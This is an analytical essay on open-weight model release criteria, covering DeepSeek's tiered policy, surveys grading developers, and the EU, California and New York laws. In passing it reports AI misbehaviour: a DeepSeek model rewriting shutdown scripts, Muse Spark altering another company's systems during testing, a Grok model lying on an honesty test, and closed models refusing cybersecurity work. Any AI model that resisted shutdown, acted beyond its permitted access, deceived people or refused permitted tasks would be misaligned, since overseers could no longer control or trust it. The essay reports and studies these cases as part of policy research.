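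The first drift is fairly harmless if DeepSeek properly reviewed the model that scored 66. A slightly weaker model in the same area is unlikely to be much more dangerous, and withholding it would protect almost nobody while the earlier model is available. The rival's score of 75 is a larger problem, because DeepSeek can treat a model that scores 74 as L1 even if the rival published its model without any safety review. The least careful developer of strong open models can therefore set the score below which releases don't need approval from DeepSeek's committee.

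Two careful companies can also end up using each other's releases to justify their own. Thinking Machines justified releasing Inkling partly by pointing to existing open-weight models. DeepSeek can compare its next model with the open-weight models available by then, including Inkling. Both comparisons may be accurate, but neither shows that the models used as the baseline are safe.

The effect depends on how DeepSeek makes the comparison. 刘 and Yicai Global describe L1 in terms of *capability*, while 程 describes it in terms of *risk*. If DeepSeek compares only capabilities, Concordia AI's results would probably put V4-Pro-0813 in L1 in every area, so it would need no committee approval. If DeepSeek also compares behaviour, the model's tendency to rewrite shutdown scripts might put it in a higher level for loss of control.

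The reference models may also be difficult to measure. DeepSeek can run open-weight rivals without filters, but it can normally test closed models only as their developers offer them. Mistral noted that several closed models refuse cybersecurity tasks. These refusals could make the frontier look less capable than it is and put DeepSeek's model in L3. The policy would then be stricter than intended, unless DeepSeek's experts adjusted for the refusals.

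### What limits the drift

The red-line analysis is DeepSeek's main protection against a release threshold that rises as competitors release better models. A red line describes an unacceptable outcome, so it should stay fixed. If a model scoring 74 could help someone cause that outcome, the outcome is still unacceptable when a model scoring 75 is already public. The fixed baselines in OpenAI's and Meta's frameworks limit increases in the threshold in a similar way.

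But under the tiers, DeepSeek has to do a red-line analysis only for models at L2 or above. Drift matters most when it moves a model from L2 to L1, where the analysis is no longer required. DeepSeek could fix this by doing the analysis whenever the best open model has advanced by a certain amount since the last analysis, whatever the new candidate's tier.

DeepSeek also promises to record five things when it estimates a model's risk: the severity of harm, its likelihood, the uncertainty and its sources, the marginal contribution, and the cumulative contribution. The cumulative contribution is directly relevant to drift. If five successive releases each raise the best open score by four points, each has a small marginal contribution, but together they raise the score from 60 to 80.

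Recording the total is an improvement on looking only at the latest step, but it doesn't prevent anything by itself. The published accounts include no limit on cumulative contribution and no rule that would send an L1 model for further review once the total grows too large.

As a further protection, DeepSeek must still evaluate an L1 model without guardrails, and 程 reports that it will not release the model if it finds the remaining risk unacceptable. A conscientious evaluator could use that rule to stop a dangerous L1 model, but outsiders would have to trust the evaluator to do so, because the tier alone would permit release.

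Relative tiers are practical for DeepSeek, which releases models often, because they let it concentrate its most demanding reviews on models that might make something new possible. A fixed threshold would avoid drift, but DeepSeek would have to define the dangerous level well in advance and revise it when the tests become too easy.

### What outsiders can check at the next release

DeepSeek has promised to publish a model card with every general-purpose model. According to 程, the model card and technical report will contain at least:

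- the model's name, version, release date and provider
- its architecture, the types of input and output it handles, its context length and its number of parameters
- the distribution channels and licence
- intended uses and known limitations
- a description of the training data and how DeepSeek handled personal information in it
- a statement confirming that DeepSeek evaluated the model under the policy, with the risk areas covered, a summary of results (including outside tests), the main conclusions and the reasons for release

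The confirmation statement is the most useful item because its absence would be easy to notice. If DeepSeek releases a new general-purpose model without one, that promise will count as *shown not applied*. Publishing a statement would prove less, since the company could fill it with general assurances.

| Requirement | What outsiders can check | What can stay inside DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation in four areas | Whether the card covers all four and summarises the results | The full results and test materials |
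| A tier for each area | How the published weights compare with other open models on public tests | The tiers, reference models and tests that DeepSeek used |
| Unguarded evaluation | Whether similar tests of the weights give similar results | The date and details of DeepSeek's own tests |
| Committee approval from L2 | Whether the card mentions it | The discussion, any dissent and the evidence that members saw |
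| Safety margin at L3 | Whether the reasons for release refer to one | The analysis and the size of the margin |
| Refusal to release a risky model | Any announcement that DeepSeek chooses to make | Models that it paused, replaced or altered |

The promised contents do not include the model's tier. This is a serious omission because outsiders need the tier to know which conditions applied. They can estimate it by comparing the published weights with other open models, but a result near the boundary would depend on which test they used. The frontier comparison is even harder, for the reasons above.

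DeepSeek's next release would be much easier to judge if its card included the four tiers, the names of the reference models and the date of any committee approval. None of this would reveal how to misuse the model. If DeepSeek released an L2 model with this information and with unguarded results that could have weighed against release, there would be a good case for classifying it as *shown applied*. For an L3 model, outsiders would also need to know roughly how large a margin DeepSeek considered sufficient.

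刘 doubts whether companies will keep voluntary promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. DeepSeek would face that conflict most sharply with a model capable enough to reach L3, which its users would also most want to download.

### The policy's first days

The policy may already have disappeared from DeepSeek's website. On 4 December, 观察者网 reported that the company had removed the document, and published screenshots of the transparency page from that day and the day before. DeepSeek's reason is unknown, but it might have been correcting, moving or reconsidering the document. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), published the same day, linked to the document and did not mention a removal. ChinaTechNews later described the policy as if it were in force.

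Other people kept copies of DeepSeek's 3 December promise, so its wording survives, as does the wording of Microsoft's vanished condition for restoring VibeVoice. The copies don't show whether DeepSeek still considers itself bound by the promise.

崔 (2026) reported in *热点回应丨DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* that on the evening of 2 December DeepSeek released code from DeepInfer, software for running models efficiently on Huawei's Ascend chips. The company had been using the software to serve V4.1 Flash, which was available before the policy. Inference code contains none of a model's learned parameters, so the release needed no tier or confirmation statement.

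There is no record of DeepSeek releasing new weights between the policy's publication and 5 December, so no model card has had to include the promised statement. V4.1 Flash would have been an interesting first case because it outscored Mistral Large 4 on the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index. If it was the strongest open-weight model in that area, a successor that matched it would start in L2 for cyberattacks and need the committee's approval, unless a rival had released a stronger one by then.

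## Surveys that score many developers at once

Case studies favour developers that document what they do, so they are a poor guide to what most developers do. Surveys cover more developers in less detail. The survey closest to the question of release criteria is *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND. It reviewed how developers had evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released from January 2025 to April 2026. The review used four criteria, PE1 to PE4, for what the paper calls "proportional evaluation". One family met all four, and most met none.

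RAND's summary does not define the four criteria, name the successful family or explain how the reviewers treated unpublished tests. The family was probably gpt-oss. The reviewers say that existing evaluation practices, largely designed for closed models, miss risks specific to open weights, most obviously tampering. Casper and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with the RAND review, argue that a full assessment has to cover fine-tuning, direct edits to a model, pruning (deleting parts of it) and steering (changing its internal activity as it runs). To their knowledge, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported pre-release tests of hostile fine-tuning. If the RAND criteria include such tests, few other families could have passed.

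The result makes OpenAI's work on gpt-oss look exceptional, but it doesn't show that the other developers broke their own rules. The reviewers set the criteria themselves, and RAND published the review after all 37 families had been released. The result also doesn't show that most developers ran no suitable tests, because outside reviewers depend heavily on what developers publish.

### Scores for keeping promises

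Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an excerpt from the original text, and applied them to all 16 companies that had signed. They accepted as evidence only material that the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator and agreed on 363. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

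The average score was 52%, according to Wang and colleagues' published abstract. Other versions of the paper give 53% or 54%, and the 16 company scores it lists average 52.5%. Among signatories that publish at least some model weights, the scores vary widely:

| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% |
| Google | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | 73.3% |
| Meta | 66.7% |
| IBM | 53.3% |
| Nvidia | 50.0% |
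| Cohere | 43.4% |
| Stability AI | 36.7% |

These figures are weak evidence about open releases specifically. For indicators about a particular model, the researchers looked at the company's flagship, so Google's score probably reflects Gemini more than Gemma. OpenAI had not yet released gpt-oss.

The indicator closest to a release criterion is whether a company reports the adversarial testing it used to decide if deployment was appropriate. A company could satisfy the wording by describing its tests, without stating a result that would have stopped the release. Another indicator is whether red teaming covered every risk area named in the commitments, and only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for that.

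The Midas Project, a watchdog group, graded the sixteen original signatories of the Seoul commitments in its Seoul Commitment Tracker. In a February 2025 press release, carried by Journal of Cyber Policy as *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), the group said that most signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had failed to live up to every component of the commitments.

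The developers under that verdict had very different records. Meta had published a framework before the deadline, xAI had published a draft, and Mistral had published nothing. The press release came little more than a week after the deadline and months before Llama 4 and Grok 2.5, the first real tests of Meta's and xAI's frameworks, so the group could judge the policies mostly as written. The tracker's creator called the grades an opinionated take and advised readers not to take them too seriously.

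METR's later list records only whether each signatory has published a framework, which makes it more useful here. Five of the six signatories it lists without one are known for publishing weights: Mistral, Zhipu (now Z.AI), MiniMax, 01.AI and the Technology Innovation Institute, which makes the Falcon models.

*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve frameworks on quality. A company that adopted the best practices found among its peers would score 54%, three times the median, which puts the median at about 18%. The study also found many commitments too vague for anyone to determine whether a company had kept them. xAI's "may utilize" wording has the same problem, which better disclosure alone would not fix.

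### When silence counts as failure

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company that scored zero on a commitment in their study may have acted on it without saying so publicly. The companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting.

The researchers nevertheless defend judging companies on what they disclose, because the promises were public and high-profile and many of the companies say they support transparency. Using only the companies' own documents also gives each company control over its score. No company met all three indicators on model-weight security, where secrecy is easiest to justify, but each indicator was met by at least one company. This suggests that others could disclose more without harm.

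This is a good defence of the study as a measure of disclosure, but a weaker one of the scores as evidence of conduct, to a degree that depends on what the company had promised to publish. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer applied a criterion, then finds no published tests. If half of the developers that apply a criterion publish their tests, and 5% of the others publish something similar, the observer should lower the estimate to about 34%. If 90% of those that apply one would publish, because they had promised to, the estimate should fall to about 10%. The developer would score zero on a yes-or-no scale in both cases.

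### The AI Safety Index

Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) covers nine companies and goes well beyond promises, with 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts read the evidence for each company and graded each area from A to F, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The Institute then averaged their grades. Anthropic came first with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which publish some weights but keep their best models closed, each got a C. The six below them all publish weights:

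| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- |
| Z.AI | D- | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- |
| xAI | F | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

Of all the surveys' measures, the risk assessment grade comes closest to measuring whether companies do what they say, because the Institute designed it to cover assessments that companies have carried out, not ones they have promised. But it covers current flagship models, and it combines dangerous-capability tests, trials with human participants, outside review and bug bounties in one letter grade. Readers therefore can't tell from Meta's D+ whether the company applied a particular condition when deciding to release a particular model.

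The framework grades are harder to interpret. In June 2026 Z.AI, Alibaba and DeepSeek all lacked a published framework, yet the first two each got a D- and DeepSeek got an F. The Institute makes the same comment on each, that the rating largely reflects Chinese regulation. Since all three operate under that regulation, the panel must have seen some other difference. The Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see whether one reviewer or all seven drew the distinction.

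The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) had already warned that the index scored Chinese firms on norms, such as self-governance and information-sharing, that are much less prominent in Chinese corporate culture. It added that Chinese companies rely less on self-governance because China regulates advanced AI.

The 2026 grades are also going out of date. The Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before Meta released the weights of any Muse model and six months before DeepSeek published its policy.

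The index is good at recording changes in policy. The Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause if they approached their red lines, in some cases by making the pledge depend on competitors. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) treated this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have built a durable replacement. Because policies change, an outsider judging an open release needs the version that was in force on the day of release.

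### Campaigners as graders

The Midas Project and the Future of Life Institute both want AI companies to be more cautious, so companies with poor grades can reasonably ask whether such groups should do the grading. The Institute's indicators include one that gives companies credit for answering its own survey and another for endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that it organised. Neither indicator measures whether a company tests its models. At least one panel member, Sneha Revanur, also runs an advocacy organisation.

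In reply, the Institute can point out that its panel is independent and includes established academics such as Stuart Russell, that reviewers have to justify their grades in writing, and that companies can supply missing facts through the survey. The two awkward indicators are only two of ten in one of six areas, so they can't explain Mistral's F in risk assessment.

The Institute also publishes the evidence behind the grades, which is a more useful protection. A reader who thinks the panel is too harsh can ignore the grades and still learn which tests a company reported. But companies have at least as strong an interest in how their record looks, and they supply much of the evidence in each of these surveys.

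### Rubrics written for closed models

Model-weight security had the lowest score in the White House study, at 17%. (The paper's results section gives 22.9%, but 17% matches the company scores it reports.) Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero, including Meta, Nvidia, IBM, Cohere and Stability AI, all of which publish weights.

The commitment covered "proprietary and unreleased" weights. One indicator is whether a company lets only relevant staff access its weights. Meta could not have passed on its flagship at the end of 2024, a Llama model that anybody could download. The commitment still matters to open-weight developers, because they have to keep a model that fails a release criterion from leaking, as the first LLaMA did. But the score doesn't distinguish a company that neglects its unreleased models from one that has little left to protect.

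Fourteen companies got full marks for watermarking audio and images, in many cases because they made no models that produce either. The scoring made no such allowance for companies that published their weights. Wang and colleagues blame the commitments, which made the same demands of companies with very different businesses, and recommend tailoring future ones.

The AI Safety Index has a similar difficulty with one of its indicators. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) records that Z.AI fully released the weights of one of its GLM models with "no tamper-resistant safeguards". It records the same for xAI's Grok-1, but labels that model "non-frontier".

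These entries accurately describe a real weakness. According to Casper and colleagues, even a model that resists thousands of steps of fine-tuning may fail against an attack that takes minutes and costs tens of dollars. But almost any open-weight model would earn the same entry, so this indicator would barely distinguish OpenAI, which retrained gpt-oss for misuse and measured the result, from a developer that uploaded its weights without checking anything.

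### Disclosures that don't carry forward

Most of these surveys score a company once, or once per edition. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) instead followed model families from release to release. They scored 41 entries, each a release or a group of variants, from 17 families on 24 indicators of what developers disclose about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. An AI model did the initial coding, and both researchers then checked every entry.

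The 27 open-weight entries averaged 5.19 out of 24 and ranged from 1 to 10. The other 14 averaged 16.07, though they were in a separate group partly because their developers also shared training code and data resources.

Newer models were not better documented. In 24 comparisons between neighbouring releases, the score fell 11 times, rose six times and stayed level seven times.

| Family | Scores out of 24, oldest release first |
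|---|---|
| Llama (1, 2, 3.1) | 10, 6, 8 |
| Gemma (1, 2, 3) | 5, 5, 4 |
| Phi (1.5, 3, 4, 4 mini multimodal) | 5, 9, 7, 3 |
| DeepSeek (LLM to V4-Flash) | 6, 6, 6, 5, 4, 3 |
| Mistral (7B, Mixtral, Ministral 3) | 1, 1, 3 |

A total score can also hide losses on individual indicators. Llama 3.1 scored two points more than Llama 2 because it gained four indicators and lost two, including the one about which languages were in the data.

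Islam and Zaman credited older documentation only if the developer stated that it still applied to the newer model. A developer could therefore lose a point without withdrawing a document or changing its methods, simply because it didn't say that the older documentation still applied.

The study excludes safety testing and release decisions, so it can't show whether anyone applied a criterion. But if developers often fail to carry forward something as uncontroversial as a description of their data, outsiders shouldn't assume that they repeated a safety test reported for an earlier model. None of the 41 entries fully disclosed how far the training data overlapped with test questions. This gap also affects safety results, because a model that has already seen the questions can get a misleading score on a public test of dangerous knowledge.

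### Does any survey match criteria to releases?

None of these surveys takes the conditions that each developer published and checks them against each set of weights it released.

| Survey | What gets a score | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Paskov and colleagues | A model family | Four criteria proposed by the reviewers |
| Wang and colleagues | A company, often through its flagship model | White House commitments |
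| Seoul Commitment Tracker | A company | Seoul commitments |
| Future of Life Institute | A company | 37 indicators chosen by the Institute |
| Islam and Zaman | A release or group of variants | 24 indicators of pretraining disclosure |

The RAND review and the pretraining study use roughly the right unit of analysis but don't apply the developer's own conditions. The White House study and the Seoul tracker use conditions that the companies accepted, but score them company by company. A single grade for Meta, for example, averages over three cases that would need separate entries in a survey that matched each model to its developer's conditions: Llama 4 under the 2025 framework; Muse Glimmer, which the 2026 framework did not cover; and Muse Spark Open, which it apparently did.

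Such a survey would take a lot of work, but it would be feasible because most of the documents are public. It would miss any model that a developer tested and then shelved without announcing it.

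## What the law requires developers to put on record

Surveys can score only what developers choose to publish. A few laws now require developers to write down how they decide whether a model is safe to release, and in some cases to follow what they wrote. The laws differ in which models they cover and who can read the record.

### The EU: a detailed record for the regulator

The EU's AI Act exempts open-source general-purpose models from some of the documentation duties in its Article 53, but not if they pose "systemic risk", as Constantin explains in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The exemption also covers only genuinely open-source models, so Muse Spark Open, with its commercial limits, might not qualify even if it poses no systemic risk.

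The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks. One way to comply is to follow a voluntary Code of Practice. Under the Code's safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories may put a model on the market only if they have judged its risks acceptable against criteria set out in a framework, with a safety margin.

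The Code creates two main records. Signatories give their unredacted framework to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these models, within five business days of approving it. They also write a Model Report for each model, which must contain:

- a detailed case for why the risks are acceptable, and the conditions under which it would no longer hold
- an account of how the company decided to go ahead, including any influence from outside evaluators
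- all the test results needed to understand the risks
- at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test

The developer should send the AI Office the report by the day of release. The Office can allow a delay of up to 15 business days, but only if the developer immediately sends its reasons for proceeding. Signatories must also check at least once a year whether they have kept to their framework, and record any lapses and the reasons.

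With these documents, outsiders could settle many of the cases they now have to class as *cannot be told*. But the public gets only summaries that leave out sensitive commercial information, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

The Code partly accounts for open weights. Signatories' safeguards have to withstand attacks such as hostile fine-tuning, given how the developer plans to distribute the model. One safeguard the Code suggests is withholding the weights at first. Signatories don't have to protect a model from theft if a more capable one is already available for download.

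Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral were among the first signatories in August 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it must demonstrate compliance with the Act in some other way. Mistral broke its Seoul promise to publish a framework, but as a signatory it may have given the AI Office an unpublished one.

Under the Act's timetable, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. The AI Office has to respect the confidentiality of the information it receives, so it could question a release without the public finding out.

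### California: a shorter record for everyone

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. According to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The main duties fall on "large frontier developers", which have trained or started training such a model and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. They must:

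- publish a safety framework and comply with it, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities and a description of how they review test results before deploying a model
- publish a report no later than the release, summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators
- publish any material change to the framework within 30 days, with a justification
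- make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about their compliance with the framework, though statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt

Smaller companies that train models above the computing threshold must provide a simpler report, with details such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. The law's civil penalties apply only to the large developers and can reach $1 million per violation. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for them.

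SB 53 covers open-weight models because its definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for others to copy or modify. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that the reports SB 53 requires are public, whereas the EU requires developers to disclose directly to regulators. The public reports may contain little detail, because the law requires summaries and lets developers remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details if they describe what kind of material they removed and why.

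The law also limits one form of the marginal-risk argument. It excludes the risk from information that people can already get from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. A developer therefore can't use this exception just because a rival's open-weight model gives the same dangerous answers.

SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing safety risks if they report violations to the Attorney General. This could matter a great deal for release criteria, since the public learned of the missed test on WizardLM-2 only because the team chose to admit it.

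### New York: similar duties from January 2027

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so no release discussed here has had to comply with it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, after amendments that brought it close to California's law. It has the same computing and revenue thresholds, and similar requirements that developers publish a framework, follow it and report when they release a model.

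Davis Polk (2026), another law firm, describes the main differences between the New York and California laws. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. New York also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with its Department of Financial Services, which can write further rules. But the New York Act has no whistleblower protections.

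The maximum penalty under New York's RAISE Act is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The original version set these at $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

New York has started preparing to enforce the RAISE Act. It opened a registration portal on 10 November 2026, and a week later the Attorney General announced an enforcement unit and said hiring was under way, according to EconoTimes's *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). An Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

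### Which open-weight models do these laws cover?

Developers seldom publish how much computing they used to train a model, but outsiders can estimate it roughly with the same rule of six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the estimate. The table shows how much text a developer would have to train each model on to cross the thresholds.

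| Model | Parameters in use at a time | Tokens to reach 10^25 (EU) | Tokens to reach 10^26 (California and New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 5.1 billion | 327 trillion | 3,270 trillion |
| Muse Glimmer | At most 30 billion | At least 56 trillion | At least 556 trillion |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 54 trillion | 538 trillion |
| Muse Spark Open | About 42 billion | 40 trillion | 397 trillion |
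| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 4.1 trillion | 41 trillion |

Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model on about 15 trillion tokens, which puts it above the EU threshold for training compute and below the American one. gpt-oss-120b is almost certainly below both. OpenAI released it three days after the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply, but the Act probably did not require the company's worst-case test of the model.

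The figure of 42 billion parameters for Muse Spark Open comes from the name of Unsloth's compressed copy. Meta could plausibly have trained the model on more than 40 trillion tokens, which would bring it within the EU's rules for systemic risk. Reaching California's threshold would have taken almost 400 trillion tokens or an enormous amount of reinforcement learning, which the table leaves out. If the California law, SB 53, covers the model, Meta had to publish at least a summary of its risk assessments and their results by release day. A model card can serve as that report, and the fuller evaluation that Meta promised "soon" could come later.

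Total size isn't enough to determine whether SB 53 covers Mistral Large 4, DeepSeek's V4 models and Inkling, because estimates of training compute depend on the number of parameters in use and the amount of training. The law can't apply to the releases of Llama 4, WizardLM-2, gpt-oss or Grok 2.5, which all came before it took effect in 2026.

The American laws therefore probably miss many of the open-weight releases that outsiders would most like to check. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI easily pass the revenue test, but the duty to report at release depends on how much computing was used for the particular model. California's legislators acknowledged in the law's findings that models behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in future and may need further legislation. A state department has to recommend any changes to the definitions by January 2027.

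The experts who led the drafting of the EU chapter worry, by contrast, that the rules will cover too many models. They wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies with the most advanced models, but cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass the threshold of 10^25 operations within a few years. They want the Commission to update the threshold or add other criteria, such as capability. A higher computing threshold would spare small developers a lot of paperwork, but it could also remove most open-weight models from the systemic-risk rules.

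### GPT-5.3-Codex: can anyone enforce a framework?

An early dispute over compliance with SB 53 concerned a hosted model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI released this programming model in February 2026, soon after the law took effect. It was the first that OpenAI rated High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project complained that under OpenAI's framework this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions.

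Gallagher sets out the group's case in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. OpenAI announced in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but later in the report it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

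There is no public sign that the Attorney General has acted on the complaint or that a court has ruled on it. If the case reached court, OpenAI's reply might not be a complete defence. SB 53 excuses reasonable statements made in good faith, but it separately penalises failure to comply with the framework, without that exception. The court would have to decide what the framework required.

A precise threshold can also fail when its scope is unclear. xAI's August 2025 framework was loosely worded elsewhere, but it ruled out deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. According to Gallagher, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, a week later. The company argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. SB 53 was not yet in force.

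A legal duty to follow a framework may encourage companies to promise less. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate document to comply with it. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the company's voluntary policy, which contained the detailed commitments but was not legally binding. She also doubts that a $1 million penalty would deter OpenAI, then valued at $730 billion.

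The former White House adviser Dean Ball has defended letting developers decide what their frameworks contain, arguing that the technology changes too fast for legislators to define the best standards. That is a good reason to keep specific tests out of law, but a weaker reason to let companies settle disputes about their own wording, since a court or regulator can interpret a promise without having written it.

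### The federal framework that leaves out open weights

In August 2026 the Trump administration introduced a voluntary programme for testing advanced models before release. It has disclosed little about the programme, but open-weight models are apparently exempt. *White House AI Framework Excludes Open-Weight Models From Federal Security Review* (Park, 2026) describes 30 days of early access for cybersecurity tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, and says the exemption could change as the technology advances. The article appears to be machine-written, so these details need confirmation.

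MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association against proposals to restrict Chinese open models. They argued that open weights help businesses compete and adapt AI to their needs. MacCarthy accepts that a general ban on open models would be a terrible idea, but thinks the campaign went too far by also freeing them from safety reviews.

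MacCarthy's best example is Muse Spark. During cybersecurity testing of version 1.1, a testing company mistakenly left the model with internet access, and the model altered another company's internal systems. He argues that it makes no sense to review such a model when it is hosted but not when Meta plans to publish the weights of its successor. It is unclear how the programme would treat that successor, Spark 1.2, because Meta launched it as a closed model and published the weights about ten weeks later.

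Reviewers can test what an open-weight model does without its safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This answers opponents who argue that reviews are pointless for open weights because anyone can remove the safeguards afterwards. MacCarthy replies instead that people can also strip safeguards from closed models, for instance through fine-tuning. His reply is weaker and only partly convincing, because the host of a closed model keeps control over fine-tuning.

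The harder objection is to banning a model after it fails. The AI commentator Tony Peng argues that a US ban would stop legitimate companies and researchers while bad actors abroad downloaded the weights anyway. MacCarthy answers that most people get models from platforms such as Hugging Face or run them on American cloud services, which the government can reach. The history of WizardLM-2 partly supports this, because copies stayed easy to find while large platforms hosted them. Even so, a ban would mostly stop casual users, as other takedowns do, and would work far less well against a developer outside the United States.

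### China: proposals but no release rule

China has detailed regulations for AI services that companies host for the public, but by mid-August 2026 it had not barred companies from publishing weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, infers that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. He suggests this is partly because open models bring Chinese companies users and prestige, and because China can expect American developers, who are somewhat ahead, to encounter new dangers first.

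Officials and scholars are discussing tighter controls. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, describe a proposal that the law professor Chen Bing made at a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May:

| Type of technology | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Basic and general-purpose | Register with the authorities |
| Strategic and frontier | Pass a security assessment and comply with export controls |
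| Core to national security | Normally keep closed |

The Ministry of Commerce has also met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.AI) to discuss limits on the most advanced models. None of this had become law when Cheung and Wang wrote in August. DeepSeek's December policy also has tiers, but the company set them itself.

Even if China adopts such a system, outsiders may not learn much from it. A security assessment could give officials a thorough record of why a company released a model, while the public saw only that it was released. When a company withholds a model for commercial reasons, outsiders could also mistake that for a government refusal. Webster thinks Alibaba most likely withheld its strongest Qwen 3.6 model for business reasons.

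### Apertus: documentation beyond the minimum

Some developers document more than the law is likely to require. Apertus is a family of open models from ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. Switzerland is outside the EU, but the team used the AI Act's template to publish transparency documentation for the first version in September 2025.

*Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) also describes a public list of the training datasets, with their versions and licences, so that others can audit them. The team released the training code and intermediate versions of the models as well. Anyone who downloads the final models must first accept the acceptable-use policy, and the system records their acceptance. This also gives the team a way to send updates to people who deploy the models, which most open-weight developers lack.

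The larger Apertus model has 70 billion parameters, and the team trained it on about 17 trillion tokens across both versions. By the same method of estimation as before, that took about 7 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The team still ran manual tests before release on subjects including weapons, offensive cybersecurity and sexual abuse.

Outsiders can inspect far more of Apertus than of most of the larger models, which shows that a publicly funded team can afford this level of disclosure. The AI Act's template covers how developers built a model but not which test result would have stopped its release, so a developer could complete every field without having a release criterion.

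## How a release criterion could be made checkable

Open weights are unusually easy to check after release because anyone with enough hardware can download the exact files the developer published and test them without the developer's help. With a hosted model, outsiders often can't tell which system they are testing. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, sent the same prompt to six OpenAI model names over two months and collected 69,600 responses. OpenAI attached an identifier to each response for the configuration behind it. Every model name returned at least 37 different identifiers, including the four names that contain a fixed date. Many of the changes may have been harmless, but an outsider can't tell which ones mattered.

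To make a release criterion checkable, a developer has to choose a test that others can repeat and keep dated records of everything the weights don't show, including who approved the release, how earlier versions scored and which models the developer shelved.

### The parts of a checkable criterion

| Part | What it lets outsiders see | A case where it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Publication before the release | Whether the developer could have written the rule to fit the model | Thinking Machines published its principles after releasing Inkling |
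| A named test | What the developer measured, so that others can measure it again | The WizardLM team never identified its toxicity test |
| A numerical threshold | Which results rule out release | OpenAI set no failing score for GPT-2 |
| A named decider | Who is responsible, and whether they gain from the release | Version 3.1 of Google's framework doesn't identify the deciding body |
| A stated consequence | What the developer must do after a bad result | Mistral named no finding that would delay Large 4 |
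| A dated result | Whether the test came before the decision | OpenAI did not date its individual gpt-oss tests |
| A hash of the weights | Whether the developer published the files it tested | Mistral kept training Large 4 after opening the preview |
| A public history of changes | Whether the developer relaxed the rule, and when | Microsoft dropped its condition for restoring VibeVoice |

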